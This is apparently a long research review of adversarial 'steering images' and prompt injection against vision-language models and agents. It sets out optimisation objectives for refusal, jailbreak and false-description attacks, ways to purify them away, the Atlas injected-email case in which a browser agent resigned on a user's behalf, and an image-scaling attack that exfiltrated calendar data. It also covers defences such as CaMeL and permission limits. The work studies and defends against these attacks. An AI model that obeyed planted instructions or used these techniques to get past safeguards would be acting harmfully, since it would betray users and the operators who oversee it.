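| Model that reads the photograph | Random noise | Made on LLaVA-1.5 | Made on Qwen2.5-VL |
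|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 7.0 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 11.6 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| GLM-4V | 13.5 | 37.7 | 26.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.5 | – | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.9 | 56.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 20.3 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4 | 24.0 | 35.0 |

PrivMark beat random noise in all 14 combinations, by 2.3 to 36.6 points, which is good evidence that some of the steering carries over. The evidence that it will protect a photograph is much weaker. On the three closed models, it beat noise by 2.6 to 13.6 points, and Gemini still produced about 94% of the trait words it had used before. The results cover only volunteered traits, so they don't show whether the refusals also carry over.

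PrivMark images made on LLaVA-1.5 also make GPT-4o less accurate. Its accuracy on OK-VQA was 73.4% with unaltered pictures, 70.2% with random noise and 62.9% with the PrivMark images. Compared with noise, PrivMark raised suppression and lowered accuracy by about 7 points each.

The main obstacle seems to be the vision encoder rather than the steering vectors. Vectors computed separately on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had a cosine similarity above 0.7 at every layer, and Xing and colleagues conclude that the same pixels change activations differently when they pass through a different encoder. They suggest optimising each photograph against several encoders at once, but haven't yet tested this.

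### Blocking every question or only some

ImageProtector makes a VLM refuse any question about a photograph. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leave My Images Alone*, pick a refusal sentence $r$, such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", and make it as likely as possible across a set of models $M$ and practice questions $Q$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\frac{1}{|M||Q|}\sum_{m\in M}\sum_{q\in Q}\log p_m\big(r \mid x+\delta,\, q\big)$$

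Photographs altered within a budget of 8/255, using 50 general practice questions written by a language model, made six open models refuse an average of 86% of new questions about the pictures. The rate was 95% when the owner knew the exact question in advance. Protection weakened in longer conversations, with refusals on LLaVA-1.5 falling from 88% to about 70% when someone repeated a question over several rounds.

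Preparing a photograph against general questions took 45.6 minutes of processor time. At that rate, an album of 20 pictures would take about 15 hours. PrivMark would take 5 minutes, not counting the time to train its starting network.

ImageProtector is meant to block every question about an image, so it isn't designed to preserve accuracy on OK-VQA. Xing and colleagues nevertheless criticise it, in their comparison with PrivMark, because that accuracy fell to between 27% and 49%. Blocking every question would still matter to many owners, because a blind friend who asked a VLM to describe a holiday picture would also get a refusal.

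Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, try to block only harmful questions. Their method, ProAda, alternates between two goals. For a harmful question $q_h$, it pushes the answer towards "Unknown". For an ordinary question $q_g$, it keeps the answer close to the one the model $f$ gives for the unaltered photograph:

$$\min_{\delta}\max_{\delta_t}\;\mathcal{L}_h\big(f(x+\delta,\,q_h+\delta_t),\,\text{Unknown}\big), \qquad \min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}_g\big(f(x+\delta,\,q_g),\,f(x,\,q_g)\big)$$

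The term $\delta_t$ slightly alters the embedding of the harmful question to make it harder to block, so that the photograph's protection also works against other wordings. A simple classifier discards any alteration that makes the question harmless. Without that check, only 71.5% of harmful questions were blocked.

Bai and colleagues tested ProAda on 200 photographs containing private information, such as passports, credit cards and medical conditions. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, BLIP-2 answered "Unknown" to 93.0% of harmful questions and gave nearly its original answer to 92.4% of ordinary ones. The best earlier method by their combined score reached 88.5% and 77.8%. The test included the questions used for optimisation, which made up a fifth of the harmful questions and a twentieth of the ordinary ones. Even if all of those succeeded, the rates on new questions would be about 91%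 and 92%.

ProAda therefore shows that a photograph can steer a model differently depending on the question, at least on the model it was made for. Someone still has to decide in advance which questions are harmful. The researchers' list includes "What items were purchased in this receipt?", which the receipt's owner might well want to ask.

Transfer to other models was poor. On LLaVA-1.5, only 10.4% of answers to harmful questions changed. On InstructBLIP, 53.8% changed but only 9.6% became "Unknown", and a changed answer can still reveal something private. The paper gives ProAda an overall transfer score of 63.8%, but this averages in the ordinary questions, so an image that had no effect would score 50%.

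### The same perturbation as an attack

Two years before ImageProtector, the same four researchers presented this optimisation as an attack called MLLM-Refusal. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that posts altered pictures online to sabotage a competitor. When people use the pictures with the competitor's model, it refuses to answer harmless questions, and they become frustrated with it. MLLM-Refusal optimises the same objective as ImageProtector, and the two papers report identical refusal rates on LLaVA-1.5.

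For questions unrelated to the picture, images made for LLaVA-1.5 caused refusals only 1% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, and 8% on Qwen-VL-Chat. This suits the saboteur, whose own model should keep working, but it leaves the owner of a photograph protected only against the models used to create the protection.

Both papers test the same ways of removing the perturbation, which protect the competitor's customers in the 2024 paper but help someone get past the owner's protection in the 2026 paper. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 of the 255 colour levels, cut refusals on LLaVA-1.5 from about 90% to nearly zero, but also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 92% to about 80%. Two steps of DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, had a similar effect on refusals and lowered accuracy to 78%.

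These refusal images work across many questions, as steering images do. The results are therefore direct evidence that purification can remove a steering signal of 8/255 when the signal's maker hasn't prepared for purification, and also that a photograph's protection can be removed.

Shao and colleagues call noise an insufficient defence against ImageProtector because it reduces the model's accuracy. That objection matters for a company that would have to add noise to every customer's picture. Someone extracting private details can add noise only to the photographs that produce a refusal, since the refusal itself suggests that the picture has been altered. LLaVA-1.5 answered only about 3% of questions about protected photographs correctly, so adding noise could greatly improve its accuracy on them. The size of any improvement is unknown because the papers measure accuracy after processing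 only on clean pictures.

PrivMark reveals less when it only removes details from a description, but strong JPEG compression removed about half of that effect in the earlier tests. ProAda was more robust in its own tests on BLIP-2. Blur, noise and reduced colour depth lowered the share of "Unknown" answers from 93.0% to between 80% and 82%, and rotation lowered it to 62.0%. However, ProAda's budget is twice ImageProtector's, and Bai and colleagues didn't test it against DiffPure or JPEG compression.

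An operator who processes every upload to remove hostile steering may therefore also remove the owner's protection. A more selective filter wouldn't solve this, because ImageProtector and MLLM-Refusal can produce exactly the same file from the same photograph, and the pixels don't show whether the person who altered them was protecting their privacy or sabotaging a competitor.

An operator who wants to respect owners' wishes could instead read them from a label in the file, and then purify the pixels freely. Owners need a perturbation against operators who would ignore such a label, but those operators can purify the picture too. Protective perturbations are most useful against services that neither read labels nor purify images, and run a standard model on whatever people upload. Xing and colleagues claim protection only in that setting, including the mild recompression such services apply.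 They leave open whether PrivMark would survive an attacker who optimises against it, and warn that their evidence does not support describing it to users as a privacy guarantee.

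## What limits the harm when a steering image gets through?

A steering image that gets past every filter does harm only if the VLM writes or does something that helps the attacker. A chatbot may give a bad answer, but the user can still ignore it. An agent is a VLM that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. It reads screenshots, web pages and uploaded documents, any of which may contain an attacker's image, and it can send messages, buy goods or approve applications before anyone checks its reasoning.

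Developers have published far more about prompt injection in agents than about steering. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a hostile email contained instructions for the company's browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, resigned on the user's behalf and never wrote the reply. Most users would eventually notice this, but a steered agent might complete its task with worse judgement, for example by choosing a supplier because it had just seen that supplier's doctored product photo.

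### What developers have measured

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that safeguards for its Chrome extension cut the success rate of prompt injection from 23.6% to 11.2% when the agent worked without asking for approval. The safeguards included new instructions about sensitive data and blocked financial, adult and piracy sites. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate".

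Three months later, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The original safeguards lowered the success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Improved safeguards, including better classifiers that scan untrusted content for planted commands, lowered it to 1.4%.

The next table comes from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. In the computer-use tests, the model operates a graphical interface directly, and the safeguard is a set of probes that check the output of the model's tools for injected instructions. In the browser tests, a classifier also blocks dangerous actions.

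| Model | Setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14 | 5.11 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5 | 0.08 |
| Mythos 5 | Browser | 29.7 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 3.70 | 0 |

The safeguards made much more difference in the browser. The classifier on outgoing actions may be the reason, but the attacks also differed, so we can't tell from the table.

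Opus 5's 0.54% attack success rate in computer use represents about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, and all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time without the probes and 3.5% with them. The zeros in the browser tests come from 129 environments, too few to rule out attacks succeeding in around 2% of similar environments.

An attacker who can keep trying is also much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

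Results also change with the test. In July, 0.56% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in coding tasks without probes. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the figure at 2.68%. Part of the increase may be because the later test passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack.

The September card also includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan runs on models from several developers. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest in graphical computer use, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later in September, reports results similar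 to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

According to OpenAI's post on Atlas, the company trains its browser agent on attacks that an automated attacker discovers, and the agent asks for confirmation before steps such as a purchase or an email. Users can also run it logged out, without their account credentials. Fortune (2025) describes Watch Mode, which is meant to keep users alert while the agent works on sensitive sites. OpenAI's post gives no success rates. In the July edition of the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

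Google DeepMind (2025) also recommends several layers of defence for Gemini. Its white paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), covers attackers who adapt to the model they target.

All this work concerns planted instructions. Some of the attacks in Anthropic's browser tests reached the model through screenshots, and the company's November post lists manipulated images among the places its classifiers check for commands. But none of the tests is described as using images with optimised pixels, so the success rates can't be applied to steering images. Steering images could be harder to catch, because they contain no command for a probe to detect. They could also be less effective, because attacks on these closed models have to rely on transfer from other models.

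### Limits that don't depend on the model

Some restrictions work the same way whatever has influenced the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes several for Duet, an agent that works in a cloud browser while its user is away. Duet may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves, and it must ask before every payment. The model never receives passwords or the sign-in tokens for connected apps, because users type passwords into a form that sends them directly to the cloud browser and a separate service adds the tokens.

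Duet also has an instruction never to share credentials, full card numbers or government identification numbers. An image that lowers refusal might make the model less likely to follow that instruction, but it couldn't make the model reveal a password it had never received. Operators worried about steering should therefore put their most important restrictions in the software around the model, not only in its prompt.

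Narrow permissions also limit how much an attacker can gain. Suppose someone sends a bank $N$ doctored loan applications. The steering raises each one's chance of approval by $\Delta p$, and each bad loan costs the bank an amount $L$. The expected extra loss is

$$N\,\Delta p\,L$$

With 50 applications ($N$), a $\Delta p$ of 0.2 and a loss of £1,500 per loan ($L$), the total is £15,000. The bank doesn't know $\Delta p$, but it can reduce $L$ by capping the size of loans it approves automatically, and $N$ by limiting how many applications it accepts from one broker.

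Permissions offer no further protection below that ceiling. The screener is allowed to approve small loans, and the permission check blocks only forbidden actions, so it lets through a small-loan approval even when a steering image biased the decision.

### Separating reading from acting

Another common measure is to treat everything in an image as untrusted data, which the model may use as evidence but must not take instructions from. Anthropic trains Claude to do this by rewarding it for recognising and refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages. A steering image contains no instructions, so the model can follow this rule perfectly and still be steered. A model that screens loan applications, for example, has to read the payslip, and reading it is enough for the pixels to affect the model's activations.

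Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) propose a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values for the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each action against a policy before taking it.

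Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send a document to the address in some meeting notes. Hostile notes could supply the wrong address, but they couldn't add a step that deletes the user's files. The policy could also block sending the document to an address from an untrusted source. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

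CaMeL protects the order of the steps and the movement of data between them. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop attacks that change only the content of a text, such as a false summary of an email. A biased loan assessment is a similar case. If a program has the second model judge whether a payslip shows a stable and sufficient income, and approves the loan when the answer is yes, a steering image can change a doubtful no into a yes while the program runs exactly as written. The interpreter tracks that the answer came from an untrusted document, but so do the answers for honest applications. A policy against acting on such answers would therefore send every application to staff.

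The bank would gain more from this separation if it left the second model less to judge. It could ask the model only for the income, the employer and the date, then apply the lending rule in ordinary code. Suppose the rule caps monthly repayments at 35% of income. An applicant who earns £2,400 a month and repays £900 is at 37.5%, so the code rejects the application even if the image has steered the model towards approving it. To get it approved, the attacker would have to make the model read the income as at least £2,572.

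An attacker might manage that, since Bailey and colleagues forced LLaVA to print a chosen string. But the bank can compare a number with the output of a different text reader or with the employer's records. It is much harder to check whether an income is "stable and sufficient". Some parts of the assessment will still need judgement, such as whether a payslip looks genuine or a gap in employment matters, and a steering image could influence those.

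### What a person sees before approving

Human confirmation works only if the person can see what is wrong. Duet's approval requests show the proposed action, its destination and its content, so a user could spot an email addressed to a stranger. If a steering image has led the agent to choose a worse supplier, the request will show that supplier's correct name and price but may omit the better offer the agent passed over.

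A loan officer has a similar problem when reading a steered model's summary, because the summary may leave out the applicant's debts or make them sound minor. Deciding from the original documents before reading the model's recommendation would be safer. Doing this for every application would remove much of the reason for using a model, but a bank could do it for large loans and a random sample of small ones. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without much thought.

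Duet also has an automated check, separate from the model doing the task, of whether each action matches the user's intent. Buying a poor printer still matches the intent of someone who asked for a printer. Anthropic says that the corresponding check in Claude in Chrome has access to the latest screenshot. This should help it assess what a click will do, but could also expose it to a steering image on the page. The image's effect on the checker would depend on how well it transferred.

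Users can also approve a picture that differs from the one the model receives, because many services shrink large images first. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, Morozova and Hussain (2025), of the security company Trail of Bits, made images that look ordinary at full size but show written instructions after shrinking. One of these images got Google's Gemini command-line tool to send a user's calendar data to an outside email address, in a setup that allowed tool calls without confirmation.

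The attack is possible because shrinking an image throws away most of its detail. Suppose a service shrinks a 1,344 by 1,344 pixel image to 336 by 336, keeping one pixel from each 4 by 4 block. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the entire smaller image while changing only about 6% of the original. Other methods calculate each new pixel from several old ones, which makes the attack harder to construct but doesn't prevent it.

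Morozova and Hussain hid readable text. Nobody seems to have published a test of hiding a steering image this way, but the method could help VISOR attackers disguise their static. A large photograph that turned into static only after shrinking would look much less suspicious when uploaded.

Morozova and Hussain recommend that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or show users the image the model will receive. A preview would expose hidden text or static, but it wouldn't expose changes of 8/255 or help when an agent takes its own screenshots and nobody is watching. Any detector should examine the image after shrinking, since that is the version that can steer the model.

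### Watching for changes in behaviour

An operator could look for steering by regularly asking the system the same test questions and comparing the answers with earlier ones. There seems to be no published evidence on whether this detects steering images. General-knowledge questions would be a poor choice, since the VISOR images barely changed MMLU scores. A bank would need questions that test how often its screener approves weak applications.

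The image also has to be present during the test. A steering image affects the conversation that contains it, so the model would behave normally in a nightly test run in a new conversation. Nightly tests are better at detecting lasting changes, such as a faulty model update. They might also detect steering that has affected an agent's memory. Duet, for example, keeps its conversation history and memory between tasks until the user deletes them. If a steered agent recorded that a supplier was reliable, the note could influence purchases after the image was gone.

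To test for steering in a new upload, the operator could ask the model the fixed questions with that image attached. Suppose the image lowers the average refusal share by 0.226, as it did on LLaVA-1.5 in the revised VISOR results, and the change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. As with a projection detector, catching 95% of such images with one false alarm per 100,000 harmless ones takes a shift of about 5.9 standard errors. The number of questions needed is then

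$$n = \left(\frac{5.9 \times 0.3}{0.226}\right)^2 \approx 61$$

A bank that receives 500 documents a day would need about 30,000 short answers a day, which may be affordable. A chatbot that receives a million images a day would need 61 million. The calculation also assumes that harmless images never change the answers. Some will, and asking more questions doesn't remove the false alarms they cause.

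The bank could also monitor its approval rate for each broker. If it normally approves 60% of applications, it would expect to approve about 60 of every 100 from a typical broker, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 75 approvals would be three standard deviations above that. With only ten applications, the standard deviation is about 1.5, so eight approvals instead of six would mean very little. This monitoring could expose a broker who submits doctored payslips for months, but not an applicant who sends one. An honest broker with unusually strong applicants would also stand out, so staff would have to reread the files without the model's assessment before drawing any conclusion.

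## Can defensive steering match the scale of attacks?

Operators have to set up permissions and monitoring separately for each system, but they could in principle make one protective image and use it everywhere. Balakrishnan and Phute claim that defences scale as attacks do, and imagine a retailer using a single image for millions of conversations with all its suppliers' models. Whether that could work depends on how many prompts and models one image covers, what each use costs, and how much work it takes to keep the image effective when models change.

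### Covering many prompts

The evidence for the claim is strongest for images that keep working on new prompts. Phute and Balakrishnan optimised each single-model image on only 5 to 10 prompts, and the effect held on test sets of 50 to 300 questions. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) made jailbreak images for 30 models. Every image worked on the model it was made for, including with new harmful prompts, and safety training didn't make a model take longer to break.

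Some attacks cover far fewer prompts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, made images that force a VLM to give one fixed reply. On InternVL-2.5, images made with ordinary PGD forced the reply 92.8% of the time with the question used in training, but only 34.1% with a reworded question and 3.5% with an unrelated one. They then added a loss term that makes the model attend more to the image than to the question, which raised the success rate with unrelated questions to 95.7%. Across four models and two sets of pictures, that rate ranged from 59% to 96%.

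An image that makes the model pay less attention to the question can still serve an attacker who wants the same reply every time, but it would serve an operator badly, because the model needs the question to decide whether to refuse. One image can cover as many prompts for an operator as for an attacker only when the operator wants the same behaviour in every answer, such as politeness.

### Covering many models

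Attackers and operators who can't get a model's weights both depend on transfer, meaning that an image developed on one model also works on another. For jailbreaks and steering, most of the evidence is against such transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open VLMs. An image made for one model had little or no effect on the others, even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Optimising a single image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one model, although each step involved running all eight. The resulting images jailbroke every model in the group but none outside it. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that transferable attacks may still exist, even though they failed to find them.

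The researchers did find some transfer between very similar models. Several of their models had started from identical components and differed only in having extra training data. Claude 3 Opus scored how much the models' answers helped with harmful requests. An image made for one of these models raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target brought the target's score near the maximum. However, no image transferred to a model with an extra training stage for the layers that connect the encoder to the language model.

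A bank that lightly fine-tunes a popular open model could be exposed even if it keeps its own weights secret. An attacker could download the original, train several variants and optimise one image against all of them.

VISOR++ produces joint images, each of which steers two quite different models. The joint image for refusal lowered the refusal score to 35.3 on LLaVA-1.5 and 29.0 on Idefics2, about as much as separate images did. Joint steering was much weaker on sycophancy, scoring 62.3 and 58.1, compared with 39.3 and 39.4 for separate images. Phute and Balakrishnan also tried the joint images on seven other models. The table shows the change in points compared with a random image, and negative numbers mean a shift in the intended direction.

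| Model not used in training | Refusal | Survival instinct | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | −4.8 | −1.3 | +2.2 |
| LLaVA-Llama-3-8B | −2.7 | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −0.7 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.7 | −7.6 | −7.0 |
| GPT-4V | −2.6 | −1.5 | −3.0 |

The figures for the three closed models are the share of questions on which the behaviour appeared, because the researchers couldn't compute the usual score for them. GPT-4 Turbo's change in refusal is about one question out of 128. Its change in survival instinct is about 23 questions out of 300, which is harder to explain by chance. Seventeen of the 21 changes go in the intended direction and one goes the other way, so some of the transfer is probably real. But if the researchers used the same random image as the baseline for every model,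 that image could account for part of the consistency.

Transfer was even less reliable for images made to raise the three behaviours, which is the direction an operator would want for refusal. These images kept that direction only on the GPT-4 models. Protective pixels such as DAVSP's border and PrivMark's perturbations also lost much of their effect on other models, and Bai and colleagues found that adding various transfer techniques to ProAda helped little. The retailer in the HiddenLayer post would therefore need a separate image for most of its suppliers' models, and it couldn't optimise one for a closed model.

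Phute and Balakrishnan found that transfer improved when they went from one training model to two, and they expect larger groups to improve it further. Schaeffer and colleagues' failures with groups of eight count against this, although they targeted output text and used a simpler optimiser. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues also found weak transfer from InternVL-2.5 to three other models, both for their own method and for every method they compared it with.

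Other researchers are more optimistic that attacks can transfer between models. *GPO-V* (2026) reports strong transfer of jailbreak images between VLMs that write by diffusion, refining a whole answer in steps instead of adding one word at a time. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) aims for a single image that works with any harmful request on models the attacker has never had access to.

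### False descriptions transfer to current models

Attacks transfer much better when the attacker only wants a model to describe the wrong picture. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used open models to alter photographs, within a budget of 16/255, so that a model would describe a different, chosen picture. They tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each closed model. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4o scored the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen picture at 0.5 or higher.

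In August 2026, the attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average over five current models was 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the better of two earlier methods. Image processing gave limited protection on six slightly older closed models. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective of six processing methods cut it to 58.7%.

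*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives individual examples, including a photograph of a pizza that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all described as a scene with elephants. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer worked less well on closed models than on open ones, so the choice of method matters a lot.

These images change only what the picture appears to show, so they aren't steering images. Jia and colleagues made a new alteration for each pair of pictures and always asked for a description of at most 25 words.

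The difference may arise because vision encoders learn from similar photographs, so pixels that resemble an elephant to several encoders will often resemble one to an unfamiliar encoder too. A shift towards agreement, by contrast, happens inside a particular language model and has no standard appearance in a picture. Xing and colleagues attributed PrivMark's poor transfer to differences between encoders, but these can't be the whole explanation, because the jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues didn't transfer even between models that shared an encoder. The extra training stage that blocked transfer suggests that the connection between encoder and language model matters too.

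For a bank that uses a closed model, the more immediate danger may therefore be that the model misreads a document, not that it is steered to be agreeable when it screens loans. Asking the model only for the income and employer leaves less room for steering, but a false-description attack targets that kind of content. The published tests used everyday scenes reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, so they don't show that an attacker could change one digit on a payslip.

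### What each use costs

Once an attacker has a working image, each further use takes one upload, while the operator has to protect every request that might be hostile. Balakrishnan and Phute put VISOR's runtime overhead at zero in their post, which is roughly right for noise or a border added to a picture the user has already sent. A separate protective picture adds visual tokens, and on LLaVA-1.5 it adds 576. If an operator added one to each of a million text-only requests a day, the model would have to process 576 million more tokens daily.

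The operator can avoid most of that work by always putting the protective picture first. Activations at early positions don't depend on what comes later, so the operator can compute them once and reuse them. The model still has to attend to the picture's tokens each time it generates a word.

Worse answers to harmless requests are likely to be a bigger drawback than the extra computation. In the earlier example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 images a day, 10 of them hostile. In this illustration, a protective image stops 80% of the hostile images it is used on and spoils 2% of harmless answers, through needless refusals or lost detail. A detector catches 90% of hostile images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In the last row, the attacker has learned to evade the detector, which then catches only 20%. All these figures are invented.

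| Protection | Images protected per day | Harmless answers spoiled | Hostile images stopped, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 8.0 |
| On demand | about 10,000 | 200 | 7.2 |
| On demand, detector evaded | about 10,000 | 200 | 1.6 |

Against an unprepared attacker, leaving the protection on all the time stops 0.8 more hostile images a day than turning it on only when the detector flags an image, but it spoils 19,800 more answers. That is worthwhile only if one successful attack does at least as much harm as about 24,750 spoiled answers. If the attacker can evade the detector, always-on protection stops 6.4 more hostile images a day, and the threshold falls to about 3,100 spoiled answers. An operator therefore needs to know how well its detector withstands adaptive attacks before deciding whether to leave the protection on all the time.

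On-demand protection also requires checking every image. VLMShield takes a third of a second per check, so a million checks would occupy about four processors for a full day.

At the same rates, always-on protection would spoil about 10 assessments of harmless documents a day at a bank that handles 500 documents daily. Using it only on flagged documents would add little, because staff could read those few themselves.

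### Keeping up with new models

Even ordinary further training can make an optimised image ineffective. Schaeffer and colleagues made a jailbreak image for a VLM that had gone through its training data once, then tested it on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the harmfulness score under attack had fallen from 87.5% to about 40%, close to the 30% without an attack. Protective images may lose their effect in the same way, since they also rely on the details of one model's internal representations.

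An operator that runs its own model knows when an update is coming and can prepare a new defensive image beforehand, while an attacker may learn of the update only when its existing image stops working. Frequent small updates could therefore weaken hostile images as a side effect, at least until the attacker obtains the new weights or trains an image on enough similar models.

Replacing a protective image involves finding new settings and testing the result, as well as rerunning the optimiser. Phute and Balakrishnan searched for suitable layers, steering strengths and token positions for each combination of model and behaviour, and the best settings differed. To lower the survival score, they used eight neighbouring layers on LLaVA-1.5 and six widely spaced ones on Idefics2, with a vector multiplier three times as large on LLaVA-1.5. An operator would also have to test each new image for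 unnecessary refusals and lost accuracy. With four models and three behaviours, the operator would have to make and test 12 images, and three more whenever one of the models changed. An attacker can skip most of the tests for side effects.

Training a protective image on several saved versions of the model might keep the image effective for longer, since images made for many closely related models transferred well in the jailbreak experiments. A company that rents a closed model can't do this, so it can only repeat its tests after each update or ask the supplier to keep an older version available.

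### One success or every input

Attackers can also choose their targets. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested another false-description attack, this time using gradients from only the models' vision encoders. The encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters, so the attack takes fairly little compute. With pixel changes of up to 5% of the colour range, about 13/255, it produced the chosen description 41.2% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26.4% on FastVLM, 9.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

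A fraudster who doesn't mind which bank they target can look for one that uses a weak model. A bank can run the same tests before it chooses a model, but a good result covers only the kind of attack tested. When Zini and colleagues tried only to make the description wrong, without choosing what it should say instead, they succeeded at least 93% of the time on each of the four models.

Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. Suppose a protective image stops 95% of steering images, and an attacker sends 20 different ones. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

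$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Real attempts aren't independent, since images made in the same way often fail together. The operator can also limit uploads and close accounts that send suspicious files. Still, a defence that works on most inputs can leave a persistent attacker with a good chance of succeeding at least once.

The operator's main advantage is control over the final input. The operator can compress an uploaded picture, shrink it, add a border and decide where the picture appears among the other inputs. An operator that also has the model's weights can optimise the protective image on the model that attackers target, while attackers may have to optimise theirs on other models and rely on the effect transferring. Companies that rent closed models control only the input, yet the HiddenLayer post presents its fairness image as a solution for third-party models.

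### When a hostile and a protective image meet

Phute and Balakrishnan tested images that lower refusal and images that raise it, but not both together. The simplest guess is that their effects add up. Let $S(h,p)$ be the refusal score with a hostile image $h$ and a protective image $p$, and let 0 stand for a neutral image in either place. The guess is then

$$S(h,p)=S(h,0)+S(0,p)-S(0,0)$$

With the single-model VISOR++ images, this predicts a score of 41.7 + 83.1 − 64.3 = 60.5 on LLaVA-1.5, slightly below normal. On Idefics2 it predicts 23.1 + 94.0 − 52.0 = 65.1, 13 points above normal. The protective image would therefore cancel most of the attack on LLaVA-1.5 and more than cancel it on Idefics2.

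The effects of the two images may not simply add together. All the tokens share a fixed amount of attention, so each image could weaken the other's influence. Order could also matter, because earlier tokens can't draw on later ones. If the protective pixels form a border around the uploaded picture, some patches contain parts of both.

The attacker can also optimise a hostile image with the protective one already in place. If $A(h,p)$ is the attack success rate, then

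$$\min_p\,\max_h\,A(h,p)\;\ge\;\max_h\,\min_p\,A(h,p)$$

On the left, the operator chooses first and the attacker responds, and on the right the order is reversed. Whoever chooses second does at least as well as they would by choosing first. An operator that uses the same protective image for months lets the attacker choose second, provided the attacker can obtain the image or imitate it well.

Picking a protective image at random for each request would remove some of that advantage. Suppose an operator has two borders, and a hostile image made for either one succeeds 90% of the time against that border and 20% against the other. If the operator always uses the same border, the attacker can succeed 90% of the time. If the operator picks between the two with equal probability, either hostile image succeeds 55% of the time. The benefit would shrink if the attacker could make one image that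 worked well against both borders.

The results for UniGuard and ESIII on optimised jailbreak images come closest to testing whether defensive steering can match the scale of attacks, but they don't cover images that copy a steering vector.

A direct experiment would combine three uploaded images (neutral, random static and hostile) with three protective conditions (none, random pixels and trained pixels). The random versions would show how much of any protection comes from simply disturbing the input. If the protective image is a separate picture, the experimenter should test both orders. The departure from simple addition is

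$$I=S(h,p)-S(h,0)-S(0,p)+S(0,0)$$

If the share on each question has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the four scores vary independently, the 128 refusal questions give $I$ a standard error of about 5 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take around 900 questions. The test should also include harmless requests and free-text answers, because a protective image could do well on the refusal questions by making the model refuse everything.

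The experimenter should then repeat the test with hostile images optimised in three ways: without any protective image, with the exact one in place, and with several others of the same type. If only the first kind fails, the protective image works only against attackers who haven't prepared for it. If images optimised against similar protective images fail but those optimised against the exact one succeed, it would be worth keeping the protective image secret and replacing it often. If all three kinds fail and harmless requests still get good answers, operators who hold their model's weights would have a strong reason to use a protective image.
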